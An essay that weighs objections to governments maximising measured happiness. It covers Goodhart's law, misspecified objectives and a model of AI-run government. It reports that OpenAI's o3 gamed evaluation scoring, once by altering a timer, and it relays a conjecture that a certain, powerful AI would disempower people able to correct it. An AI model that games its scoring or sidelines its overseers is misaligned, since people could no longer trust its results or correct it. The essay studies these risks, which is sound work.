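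1. A government enforces its laws with power that belongs to all citizens together.
2. It has a right to use that power only on basic terms that all reasonable citizens could accept.
3. Reasonable citizens will always disagree about the ultimate good.

So a state may not base its power on any one view of the ultimate good, even a true one.

Landes compares happiness with religion. Few questions matter more to people than the meaning of life, but it doesn't follow that the state should promote an answer, though it may give people what they need to look for their own. He thinks advocates of happiness policy move too quickly from the fact that everyone wants to be happy to the conclusion that institutions should make them happy. They have to show that happiness is valuable and, separately, that its value obliges the state to act.

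The comparison works well against a government that tells people how to live, but less well against one that pays for therapy, because a depressed atheist and a depressed nun can both have therapy without changing their beliefs.

Welfarists can also reply that a government is neutral if it lets people judge their own lives. Frijters and colleagues favour life satisfaction partly for this reason. A monk can rate his life by his prayers and a banker by her bonus, and the government need not say who is right. But this makes the government neutral only about what satisfies people, because it still assumes that policy should increase their satisfaction.

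Suppose the members of a strict sect believe that nobody should ever be satisfied with her life, and they all rate their satisfaction as 4 whatever happens to them. Nothing the state does for them produces a WELLBY. Under the spending rule, their town would be last in line for a clinic, however ill they were. They could reasonably complain that the government was judging them by a standard they reject.

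Researchers use "happiness" to mean pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or the development of a person's capacities. Landes thinks that advocates of happiness policy face a dilemma. A government that adopts a specific account of the flourishing life takes sides between citizens who disagree about how to live. A government can avoid this by securing only the means to be happy, but then its policy is much the same as what theories of social justice, such as Rawls's, already recommended.

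Rawls applied his requirement mainly to the constitution and to questions of basic justice, so a transport ministry might still rank bypasses by WELLBYs if parliament asked it to. But the requirement does count against making welfare the purpose of the whole state.

Rawls's argument also faces the objection that reasonable people disagree about justice as much as about happiness. If disagreement rules out welfare as the basis of the state, it seems to rule out Rawls's own principles too. Rawls can answer that he defines reasonable citizens as willing to live on fair terms with others, and that his argument needs no more agreement than that. But a utilitarian who thinks that fair terms are those that produce the most welfare may suspect that Rawls's answer succeeds only because of how he defines "reasonable".

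### The charge of technocracy

In 2012 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, published a collection of essays on wellbeing and the role of government. In it, Marc De Vos wrote of "the unbearable lightness of happiness policy", and Pedro Schwartz argued that happiness is not within the government's remit. This conclusion is unsurprising from a free-market institute, but people who want a larger state can also accept it. Landes does not oppose public provision, and he observes that writers have used happiness research to support both reformist and conservative programmes. Disagreement about happiness does not by itself support a small state, because citizens also disagree about how much a government should do, and a government that does little still imposes one answer to that question.

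A different group of critics value happiness and want policy to serve it, but object to how economists propose to do so. Singh and Alexandrova (2020), in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, reply directly to Frijters and colleagues. They attribute three assumptions to them and reject them all:

- Policy should rest on facts about the net effect of a factor on happiness.
- Wellbeing policy should be technocratic and centralised.
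- The only credible objections come from people who don't value happiness.

A net effect can hide differences between people, as the city's budget shows. The parkland scored 0.031 points for each person living nearby. That average could come from a park that everybody mildly enjoys or from one that many people love and some are afraid to cross at night. Residents would know which park they had, but officials in the capital couldn't tell from the score.

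Singh and Alexandrova want the science and policy of wellbeing to be pluralistic, sensitive to context and participatory. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (2022), Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues call for moving beyond the perspective of a "social planner", an imagined official who arranges society for the best.

Frijters and colleagues leave room for local knowledge through local experiments and published estimates. But in their model of botanical gardens reporting to Kew, the local gardeners find out what grows and don't decide what is worth growing. A resident can dispute the figure of 0.031, but she can't propose that the city judge parks by something other than life satisfaction. Participation can also be unrepresentative, since the people who come to meetings about a park are often those with free evenings.

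The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer use happiness data in much of their work, but in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) they argue that it should not be. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy* (Frey and Stutzer, 2011), they object that most proposals assume a "benevolent dictator" who is able and willing to pursue people's happiness. Like the public choice theorists whom Yeager cited against Goodin, they expect politicians to be self-interested, and they think a happiness target would give governments a reason to manipulate the figures. *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) adds that citizens may lose their motive to answer surveys truthfully.

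Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to help people choose rules. They would ask which ways of deciding on taxes, such as referendums or local control, tend to leave people satisfied, whereas a government that wanted to maximise happiness would calculate the ideal rates of income tax. They imagine citizens choosing such rules by unanimous consent, without knowing what position in society they will later hold. People who disagree about the good life might still agree on rules that let each of them pursue their own idea of it.

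Much of this is compatible with the welfare standard. If self-interested politicians would misuse a happiness target, a utilitarian has good reason not to set one. She will find the requirement of consent harder to accept, although no real population has ever agreed unanimously to its constitution.

### The claim to a say

The objection from procedure concerns who makes decisions that bind everybody:

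1. Citizens are equals, and none of them is naturally entitled to command the rest.
2. They disagree about what the common rules should be, but they all have to live under the same ones.
3. Anyone who sets those rules while denying the others a say treats them as inferiors, even if she chooses well.

So citizens have a claim to an equal say that does not depend on the results.

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), warned against inferring authority from expertise. Ada's doctor may know better than Ada what she should eat, but that doesn't entitle him to decide what she eats. Rulers who know better than their subjects also need some further justification for giving orders.

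A welfarist can reply that we value procedures for their effects. Elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed and give ministers a reason to listen to people they would otherwise ignore. People may also like having a say. On this view, if a different procedure had better effects, including effects on how people feel, we would lose nothing by adopting it.

### Voting rights and satisfaction in Switzerland

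In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (1999), Frey and Stutzer tried to measure how much people like having a say. Swiss citizens can demand votes on laws, constitutional changes and public spending, but this is easier in some cantons than in others. Frey and Stutzer scored the 26 cantons from 1 to 6 for how easy it was, using criteria such as how many signatures people needed and how long they had to collect them. Geneva scored lowest, at 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft highest, at 5.69. They compared these scores with interviews of about 6,000 residents.

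Each extra point on the index went with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of people who called themselves completely satisfied with their lives, after allowing for age, income, employment and other differences. For the difference in index scores between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft, that comes to 11 percentage points. In a simpler version of the estimate, the same difference goes with about 0.46 points of life satisfaction per person, which is what Frijters and colleagues expect an unemployed person to gain from finding a job. Easier referendums seem unlikely to do that much for everybody in a canton, so other differences between the cantons may explain part of the result.

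People might also be more satisfied because referendums lead to better policies. To separate this effect from the value of having a say, *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) compares Swiss citizens with foreigners, who live under the same policies but mostly cannot vote. Citizens were more satisfied than foreigners by 0.55 points on a ten-point scale in cantons with weak participation rights, and by 0.80 points in cantons with strong ones. Frey and Stutzer attribute the extra 0.25 points to citizens' right to take part.

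In their fuller analysis, which allows for personal circumstances and the language of the canton, each extra point on the index raised the share of completely satisfied people by 3.3 percentage points among citizens and by only 1 point among foreigners. They conclude that about two thirds of the benefit comes from the procedure and one third from its results. Over the whole range of the index, the procedural part amounts to 9.1 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for being in the top income group rather than the bottom one.

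Voting itself made no detectable difference to citizens' satisfaction. They were no more satisfied in cantons with higher turnout and, if anything, less satisfied in cantons that held more ballots. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people can value a right they rarely use.

The comparison assumes that foreigners gain as much as citizens from good policies. If voters in strongly democratic cantons choose policies that suit citizens better, the gap between citizens and foreigners will widen even if nobody cares about the vote itself. Frey and Stutzer reply that national law determines most of foreigners' economic rights. The 1999 sample also included only 743 foreigners, compared with 5,391 Swiss. In that version, the difference between the effects on citizens and foreigners was not statistically significant, even by the loosest threshold in the paper.

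Language may explain more of the difference in life satisfaction between cantons than voting rights do. French-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democracy, and their residents report lower satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer controlled for each canton's majority language and still found an effect of direct democracy. But Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used a newer survey and found no robust relationship after controlling for language, and no effect within language groups.

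Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, tried twelve combinations of measures and controls on a 2006 survey of 5,565 people. Direct democracy had no substantial positive effect on life satisfaction in any of them. They also report a correlation of 0.82 between the index of rights and how German-speaking a canton is, and with only 26 cantons it is very hard to separate the effects of the two. People in cantons that held twelve ballots a year were more satisfied with Swiss democracy than people in cantons that held one, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on an 11-point scale. But people who were satisfied with democracy were only slightly more satisfied with their lives.

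These later results leave little reason to be confident that voting rights raise life satisfaction. Even if Frey and Stutzer were right, their finding would support the welfarist's view, because a say in government would then be one more source of satisfaction, which enough of something else could replace.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to who should have a vote. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter found that foreigners were less satisfied with their lives than citizens but rated Swiss democracy almost half a point higher. A government that relied on such ratings would conclude that the people it excluded from voting had the least reason to complain.

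### The democracy and the dictator

Some invented figures make it easier to assess Schultz-Bergin's comparison of an imperfect democracy with a dictator who always picks the best policy. In this example, each country has a million people, and a law's benefit is proportional to the number who obey it.

The democracy's laws would produce 300,000 WELLBYs a year if everybody obeyed them. Because people accept how parliament makes the laws, 95 per cent obey, and policing reduces wellbeing by only 5,000 WELLBYs. The total is (0.95 × 300,000) − 5,000 = 280,000 WELLBYs a year.

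The dictator's laws would produce a benefit of 400,000 if everybody obeyed them, but her subjects reject her rule and only half obey, so the laws produce 200,000. She hires more police and raises compliance to 90 per cent. That raises the benefit to 360,000, but the fear and violence reduce it by 100,000, which leaves 260,000. She was right to hire the police by her own standard, but her country is still worse off than the democracy.

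If her laws were worth more than about 422,000 WELLBYs, over 40 per cent more than parliament's, she would do better than the democracy despite the violence.

Suppose the dictator's subjects come to accept her and all obey without police. Her country then gets the full 400,000 WELLBYs, while the democracy gets 280,000. Schultz-Bergin calls a procedure legitimate to the degree that people comply for reasons other than fear of punishment. He means this as a description of how people behave, so their reasons don't have to be good. By his definition, the dictator is now at least as legitimate as the parliament.

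A welfarist might still hope that people would miss having a vote. If each citizen of the democracy gained a further 0.25 points from having one, as in Frey and Stutzer's raw figures, the democracy's total would rise from 280,000 to 530,000, and it would win again. If the later researchers are right, the vote would add nothing. Even with the extra 0.25 points each, the democracy would lose to a dictator whose laws were worth 600,000. People could also choose their own projects without a vote, as in the annexed country.

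The other objections don't depend on these totals. A pluralist will question whether there is always a best policy for the dictator to pick. If neither the hospice nor the archive is the better choice, she is merely choosing the one she prefers, and she has no better claim to choose than anyone else. Rawls would point out that Ben can obey her, perhaps out of habit, without accepting her aim. Even if she publishes her reasons, unlike the rulers in government house utilitarianism, he can reasonably reject the idea that his country exists to maximise a total.

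The procedural objection is that the ruler's subjects can't dismiss her. If they could vote her out every four years, the objection would lose most of its force, even if she kept the same policies. The objection would apply equally to an AI system that nobody could remove from office. But elections would not answer Rawls's objection. If a majority voted to make welfare the state's only aim, a minority that reasonably rejected that aim would still have to live under it.

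Defenders of democracy have to explain why an equal say is worth the welfare lost by keeping it. The dictator's advantage of 120,000 WELLBYs a year is enough to raise 60,000 people as ill as Ada from 3 to 5. If an equal say always comes first, no amount of illness could justify giving it up, and few people believe that. If it can sometimes give way, democrats have to weigh it against welfare, and Berlin would deny that the two can be measured on a common scale.

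## What happens when one measure becomes the target

Suppose citizens settle these disagreements and freely elect a government whose only aim is to raise their welfare. Its officials can't observe welfare directly, so they choose a measurable proxy for it, average life satisfaction. People's ratings may have followed their welfare fairly closely while nothing depended on them, but may stop doing so once every department is trying to raise them.

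### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law more loosely, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). According to Campbell's law, the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

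*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that often go by these names. The simplest is noise. Suppose a ministry tries 100 schemes in different towns. Their true effects on life satisfaction vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and survey error adds a random amount with the same standard deviation. If the best result is 0.36 points above the average, that scheme's true advantage is probably only about 0.18 points, because half the variation in results is error and choosing the highest result favours schemes that were lucky. The ministry still does better than it would by picking at random, and it can correct its forecast by assuming that part of any high result is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore treats noise as the easiest version of the problem to beat.

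The correction is much less reliable if a few errors are enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure ever higher can become useless or even harmful, depending on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Suppose an honest scheme never adds more than half a point to a town's average rating, but in one town in a thousand the mayor has threatened to evict anyone who gives a low rating, which adds 3 points. A ministry that compares ten towns has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a town, so it will probably pick a good scheme. A ministry that compares ten thousand will almost certainly include one and pick it, so the wider search leads to a worse choice.

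A proxy can also fail outside the range in which it was observed. Suppose that among people who work 30 to 50 hours a week, each hour less goes with a satisfaction rating 0.01 points higher. If that pattern continued, cutting everyone's hours from 40 to zero would raise their ratings by 0.4 points. But people without jobs tend to be much less satisfied. A cautious official would notice that nobody in the data worked zero hours. A system that searches every possible policy for the highest predicted score will tend to choose policies outside the observed range, because a simple formula makes its most extreme predictions there.

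Officials may mistake a sign of welfare for its cause. A ministry could raise its score without improving anyone's life by moving the survey from February to June, when people are more cheerful. Volunteers might rate their lives highly mainly because healthy people are more likely to volunteer, in which case compulsory volunteering would achieve little. The local experiments that Frijters and colleagues want would expose that mistake, but they may not show what happens when a whole country adopts a policy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, a scheme that helps 1,500 people find jobs may work partly because they take vacancies that other people would have filled.

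Finally, people can game the measure they are judged by. In the 1990s Chicago's public schools made test results more consequential for both pupils and schools. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils shared improbable runs of identical answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year, and that even small changes in incentives affected how often they did it. When the city retested some classes under supervision, scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full school year's progress on average. These figures don't include legal ways of raising scores, such as drilling pupils on likely questions. A life-satisfaction survey would be easier to game, because its questions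 have no set right answers, so false answers are harder to detect.

### Leaving something out

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still omit something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when it does harm to give a machine an objective that mentions only some of the things its user values. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

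- The user prefers more of every valued attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.
- The objective increases with each attribute it mentions, ignores the others and never changes.
- The machine goes on raising the objective as far as it can.
- If the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This is typical when each attribute adds less and less value as it grows.

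The machine will eventually push true value below any given level, however low, if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine works, because as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

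Suppose a government divides £10 billion between clinics and courts, and the true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two budgets. The government measures the benefits of clinics but not those of fair trials.

| Clinics (£bn) | Courts (£bn) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first, raising the measure also raises true value, so the government has good reason to be satisfied with its machine. Once the clinic budget passes £5 billion, the measure keeps rising but true value falls. The last step in the table adds only 1 per cent to the clinic budget but cuts the already small court budget by 99 per cent. True value has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a budget falls without limit as the budget approaches zero.

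The harm from omitting an attribute from the objective depends largely on how low that attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a video recommendation system whose designers care about four attributes but whose objective includes only two. If no attribute can fall below zero, true value drops from a possible 20 to about 14, a serious but limited loss.

A defender of life satisfaction can also argue that the measure accounts for the courts. People whose landlord can rob them with impunity will presumably rate their lives lower, so ratings would fall well before the courts disappeared. This is a good answer for anything citizens notice and care about. But it doesn't cover harm to people who give no ratings, such as foreigners and people not yet born, or to the framed vagrant, whose conviction lowers nobody else's rating as long as the framing stays secret.

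### Objectives that no formula can satisfy

Officials might try to avoid omissions by writing a complete objective. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that where decisions affect how many people will live, no complete ranking of outcomes can respect all our strong convictions. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them concerns four conditions, which come to roughly this:

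- Some equal population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
- If the badly off greatly outnumber the well off, levelling everyone to a point slightly above the badly off does not make things worse.
- Of two equal populations of the same size, the one with happier people is better.

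Suppose a million people live at a welfare level of 9, and that this population is as good as the first condition requires. Raising them to 9.1 and adding 99 million people at 0.1 is no worse, by the second condition. Moving all 100 million to 0.2 is no worse by the third condition, and raising them all to 0.3 is better by the fourth. So 100 million people at 0.3 are better than a million at 9, which contradicts the first condition. Giving up that condition means accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

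Eckersley argues that a machine couldn't avoid the problem by learning its objective from people's judgements, because people who hold all four convictions will give it judgements that form the same cycle. Designers could choose which conviction to give up, but he thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one it should be. He proposes instead that high-stakes systems treat some comparisons as uncertain.

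He also proves how much uncertainty the circle requires. The four comparisons cannot all be right, so their chances of being wrong must add up to at least one. A system that assigns probabilities to the comparisons must therefore give at least one of them a chance of one in four or more of being wrong. A system that instead declines to rank some pairs must leave at least two comparisons open, since any three would settle the fourth.

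A total utilitarian can reply that giving up the first condition is better than refusing to rank outcomes. The theorem also applies to parliaments whenever they set child benefit or immigration rules, but a parliament can choose one principle this year and change its mind the next. Eckersley thinks the danger lies in combining power with certainty. He conjectures that a powerful AI system that is certain of an open-ended objective would, in almost all cases, disempower other agents who might change its course, because they would be obstacles. He doesn't prove this, but compares such systems to totalitarian movements that were certain they were morally right.

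### AI systems that pursue the score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers used one AI model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate its scores. When they optimised answers to score well with one of these imitators, the original model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. They warned that the experiments did not cover deliberate manipulation of the imitator, because the systems were not capable enough, and that more capable systems might not follow the same pattern.

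In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt at making a program run faster, o3 altered the timer. On a broader set of tasks, METR found such behaviour in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the rates differed because the scoring code was visible to o3 in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether users would want it to behave like this, it answered no every time, so the behaviour doesn't seem to have come from a lack of information about what users want.

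These tests mostly involve software, where a program can often access the code that grades it. A system that sets tax rates has no such access to citizens' opinions, but if it also designs the survey, chooses when to send it and decides which answers to discard as careless, it can influence its own score, much as o3 could through the timer. A government could remove much of that influence by giving the survey to an independent office, as many countries already do with economic statistics.

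### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Even an honest system needs information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single mind possesses. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which worker could be spared. A central planner can't get this knowledge from statistics, which leave out such details. Prices let people respond to circumstances they don't know about. For example, if tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it.

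*Economics and Happiness Research*, by Coyne and Boettke, applies the ideas of Hayek's Austrian school and public choice theory to happiness research and the policies that economists derive from it. The difficulty for policy is that officials lack much of what people know about their own lives. Carla knows that her daughter's violin lessons are the best hour of both their weeks, and Ben knows that he could stand a longer commute if the train were quiet. An official who had only their survey scores, 9 for Carla and 6 for Ben, and the average effects of music lessons and commuting would know neither of these things.

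Hayek's argument is a strong reason to let people make choices about their own lives, but it doesn't show that those choices together maximise welfare. Prices reflect what people can pay, so a market would move the noisy road for Carla sooner than for Ada. A government can also act on the argument by giving Ada money instead of deciding how to make her happier.

Economists disagree about how far AI changes this. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens the case for decentralisation because it turns people's local knowledge into data that others can use and makes it possible to process far more data in one place. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023) that the relevant knowledge arises only when people trade their own property and bear the losses from their mistakes, so a lack of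 computing power was never the problem. Ben, for example, may not know how much he would give up for a garden until he has to choose between two real houses.

Both sides seem partly right. A system that reads every nurse's notes could learn much that a 1940s planning ministry could not, but it would learn much less about choices that nobody has yet had to make. People may also change their behaviour because the system is there. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more aggressively a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster other people and machines adapt, so that the patterns disappear. If a ministry finds that people who see a doctor six times a year are in distress and starts paying them a grant, people who are not in distress will book extra visits to qualify. The paper adds that a system can meet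 its specification exactly and still do harm in this way, and cites experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another.

### Changing what people want

Hayek assumes that a government has to discover what people want. A government can also change what they want, and lowering people's hopes may be an easier way to raise the ratings they give than improving their lives.

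Suppose a school campaign that discourages ambition costs £1 million and raises the ratings of 100,000 young people by 0.01 points each. That comes to 1,000 WELLBYs, nearly three times as many as £1 million spent on the therapy for depression in the earlier example. Officials following the spending rule would fund the campaign first, even if none of them intended any harm. A system that searches for cheap ways to raise the score could find the policy even if nobody had proposed it.

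In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell raises the same worry about machines that aim to satisfy preferences. He points out that such a machine might subtly alter people's surroundings to make their preferences easier to satisfy, and that rulers have long used culture and propaganda in much the same way.

One answer is to judge policies by the preferences people had beforehand. Anyone who would have objected to the campaign in advance could block it. But newborn children have almost no preferences about careers or music, and any schooling will shape the ones they acquire. Adults change too, and someone who hated opera at twenty may be grateful at fifty that a friend dragged her along. Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035 or some average of the two, and doesn't claim to know. A government could at least refuse to count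 a rise in satisfaction that comes from lower expectations. It would have to ask about people's hopes as well as their satisfaction, and then decide which hopes had been unrealistic.

### Several measures, floors and modest targets

Officials could watch several numbers instead of one. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends this, along with accounts from the people affected, who can report what no number covers. Several measures are harder to fake, since a mayor who threatens residents into giving high ratings may not also falsify the figures for sleeping pills. The IEA's *… and the Pursuit of Happiness*, the free-market collection in which Schwartz and De Vos criticised happiness policy, calls the idea that governments maximise GDP a "straw man", since they have always had many objectives. This is a fair reply to people who blame present troubles on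 the pursuit of GDP. But when the numbers conflict, someone still has to choose between them, and if officials do so with fixed weights, they have a single target again.

Floors work differently because they limit how far an omitted attribute can fall, so the unlimited loss in the theorem is no longer possible. If the law in the earlier example guarantees the courts at least £1 billion, the worst the machine can do is spend £9 billion on clinics, for a true value of 2.20. A floor protects well against neglect that someone has foreseen. But the vagrant needs a different floor from the courts, and a government that could list everything needing protection would have found its objective much easier to write.

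Another approach is to aim for less than the maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In one, *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor suggests having a system choose at random from the better options rather than take the best. In about ten of the ten thousand towns, the mayor threatens residents, and those towns have the highest scores. A ministry that copies the top town is certain to copy a threat. If it picks at random from the best thousand, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and it will usually find a good scheme, though rarely the best one.

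Narrow targets can do good. Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues (2010) compared England, which set strict targets for hospital waiting times, with other parts of the United Kingdom. They found that waits in England fell without apparent damage to other aspects of care. People broadly agreed that long waits were bad, and a wait is easier to define than a good life, so their finding is weaker evidence for a target covering everything a government does.

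Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the objective as the world changes. If clinics have £2 billion and courts £8 billion, and an extra pound does four times as much good in a clinic, "spend more on clinics" is a sensible instruction. It stops being sensible when each has £5 billion, so officials should replace it before then. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves matters as long as the machine wastes nothing, doesn't change the world too fast for people to respond, and lets them change its instructions. If the machine might destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Officials also have to know which spending does more good now, though they don't need a formula for every possible budget. Elections already let citizens revise a government's instructions, but a vote every four years would be a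 slow way to supervise a system that changes policy every day.

### A machine that is uncertain about its objective

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine any fixed objective. He would have it pursue people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat what people say and do as evidence of those preferences. The formal model is an assistance game, in which a person knows what she wants and a machine tries to bring it about without being told directly.

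Suppose a system is considering whether to close a rural hospital and spend the money elsewhere. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that closure would gain 100,000 WELLBYs and a 40 per cent chance that it would lose 120,000. If the system acts on its own, the expected gain is 12,000. If citizens know which outcome would occur and can stop the plan, they will allow it only when it helps, so the expected gain from asking them is 60,000. The system therefore has a reason to let them switch it off, even without a separate rule requiring it.

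The system's reason to ask citizens depends on how good their judgement is. If they are right 80 per cent of the time in either case, asking them is still worth 38,400 WELLBYs. If they are right only half the time, it is worth 6,000, and by the system's own estimate it would do better to go ahead without them. A system that becomes certain of the answer has nothing to gain from asking. Russell acknowledges that people often act against their own preferences, so a machine has to understand human error well enough to recognise when an objection is a mistake, an ability that would also be useful to a government that wanted to override its citizens.

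Russell also notes that uncertainty makes no difference if nothing can ever reduce it. The machine can then average over the possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed objective. This limits how much his proposal can do about Eckersley's problem, because it is hard to see how anything citizens do could show which of the four convictions about population is false. A system could follow one of the rules Eckersley suggests, acting only when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise asking people. People would then decide the unclear cases, but they would still need a way to do so.

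For a government, "people" also means millions of citizens who want different things. Almost any plan will meet objections from some of them. Ada, for example, may want to keep the hospital that Carla wants to close. A system that deferred to every objection would do almost nothing, so it needs a rule for weighing objections against each other. Russell lists finding such a rule among the open problems, along with deciding how to treat preferences that are malicious or concern only how one compares with others.

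## A model of government by a welfare-maximising AI

Berdoz and Wattenhofer give an AI system a fixed rule for weighing citizens' interests against each other, rather than leaving it to learn one. The system forecasts how each available measure would affect citizens' welfare, combines the welfare levels into a power mean, and picks the measure with the best long-run result. They prove that such a system could govern nearly as well as possible if its forecasts were accurate enough. No one who forecasts the effects of social policy can come close to the accuracy they require.

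### Governing as a decision process

In slides about the paper, Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a government's role, "in theory", as predicting the effects of each course of action and selecting the one that maximises social welfare. Their model turns this into a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices under uncertainty. It has these parts:

- states, each of which is a complete description of society at one moment, including every citizen's situation
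- measures, a finite list of choices that people have delegated to the system, such as tax rates
- the probability that a given measure, taken in a given state, leads to each possible next state
- a world model, which is the system's estimate of those probabilities
- a reward, which is the power mean of citizens' welfare in the state that follows

If W₁ is the power mean after one step, W₂ after two steps and so on, the system tries to maximise the expected value of

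W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives less weight to the future. Suppose a government can either subsidise petrol or train nurses. The subsidy would put average welfare at 7 in the first year and 5 in every later year. Training nurses would put it at 5.5 in the first year and 6.5 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.95, all the later years together count 19 times as much as the first, so the subsidy scores 7 + (19 × 5) = 102 and training nurses scores 5.5 + (19 × 6.5) = 129. The government would prefer the subsidy only if the discount factor were below 0.5.

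AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the aims that people want it to pursue. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a governing system as aligned if and only if it always takes the measures that maximise this expected total. They want to establish alignment before the system takes office, because a single bad decision could outweigh all the good ones. In the caption to a diagram comparing democratic and autonomous government, they write that reliable alignment mechanisms must replace transparent elections. Their definition takes no account of the claim to an equal say, so a system that nobody can vote out can count as aligned when an elected parliament that falls slightly short of the maximum does not.

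### How accurate the forecasts must be

No real system will always find the best measure, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a weaker standard. A system is "probably approximately aligned" if, whatever state society is in, there is a high probability that its expected total falls short of the best possible one by no more than a tolerated loss, ε. Their main theorem is that such a system exists, and can work out its decisions in a finite number of steps, if the error of its world model is always below

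ε²(1 − γ)⁴ ÷ 8R²

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals.

They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides the true probability of each outcome by the model's probability, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each by the outcome's true probability. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match. If a policy has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and the model puts the chance at 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.02.

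Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the government tolerates a loss of 5 per cent of the range R. The error must then stay below

0.05² × 0.05⁴ ÷ 8 ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. For a measure with an even chance of success, the model's estimate would have to lie between about 49.997 and 50.003 per cent. A ministry that tried to estimate the chance by experiment would need about 250 million independent trials to bring the standard error down to that size. The limit also applies to every measure in every possible state, including states that no society has ever been in.

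The limit is this strict even though the tolerated loss is large. On a welfare scale from 0 to 10, losing 5 per cent of the range is equivalent to making every citizen half a point worse off for ever, about as much as an unemployed person gains by finding a job. A government that gave more weight to the future would need still better forecasts, because errors accumulate when planning further ahead. The British Treasury's discount rate comes to 1.5 per cent a year when applied to welfare, and at that rate the permitted error is about 130 times smaller.

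The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system with a worse model might still govern well, though the theorem wouldn't guarantee it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing once the model's estimate of a 50% probability can be off by more than about 0.06 percentage points, because the loss the theorem allows is then at least as large as the difference between the best possible future and the worst.

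To prove the theorem, Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe a system that meets the standard. It uses the world model to draw many possible next states for each measure, draws further states from each of those, and asks a sample of citizens how well off they would be in them. It then takes the measure with the best estimated total. In the example above, suppose the world model is perfect, the government has only two measures to choose from and it accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing the standard. By their formulas, the system must still look 158 steps ahead and draw about 13 trillion next states for each measure at every step. If it judges states by average welfare, nearly every citizen has to rate about 35 billion hypothetical societies for each measure. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the system "computable", which means only that the calculation would eventually end. They acknowledge that it is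 demanding and leave finding a more efficient one to later work.

The theorem doesn't cover a government that bases its decisions on the lowest welfare level, because a sample can easily miss the person who is worst off. In a country of a million citizens, a random sample of 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing that person.

### What the assumptions set aside

Several objections from earlier sections don't arise in this model, because Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the conditions behind them never occur.

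| Assumption | Difficulty that it sets aside |
|---|---|
| The population never changes | How to count migrants, births and people not yet born |
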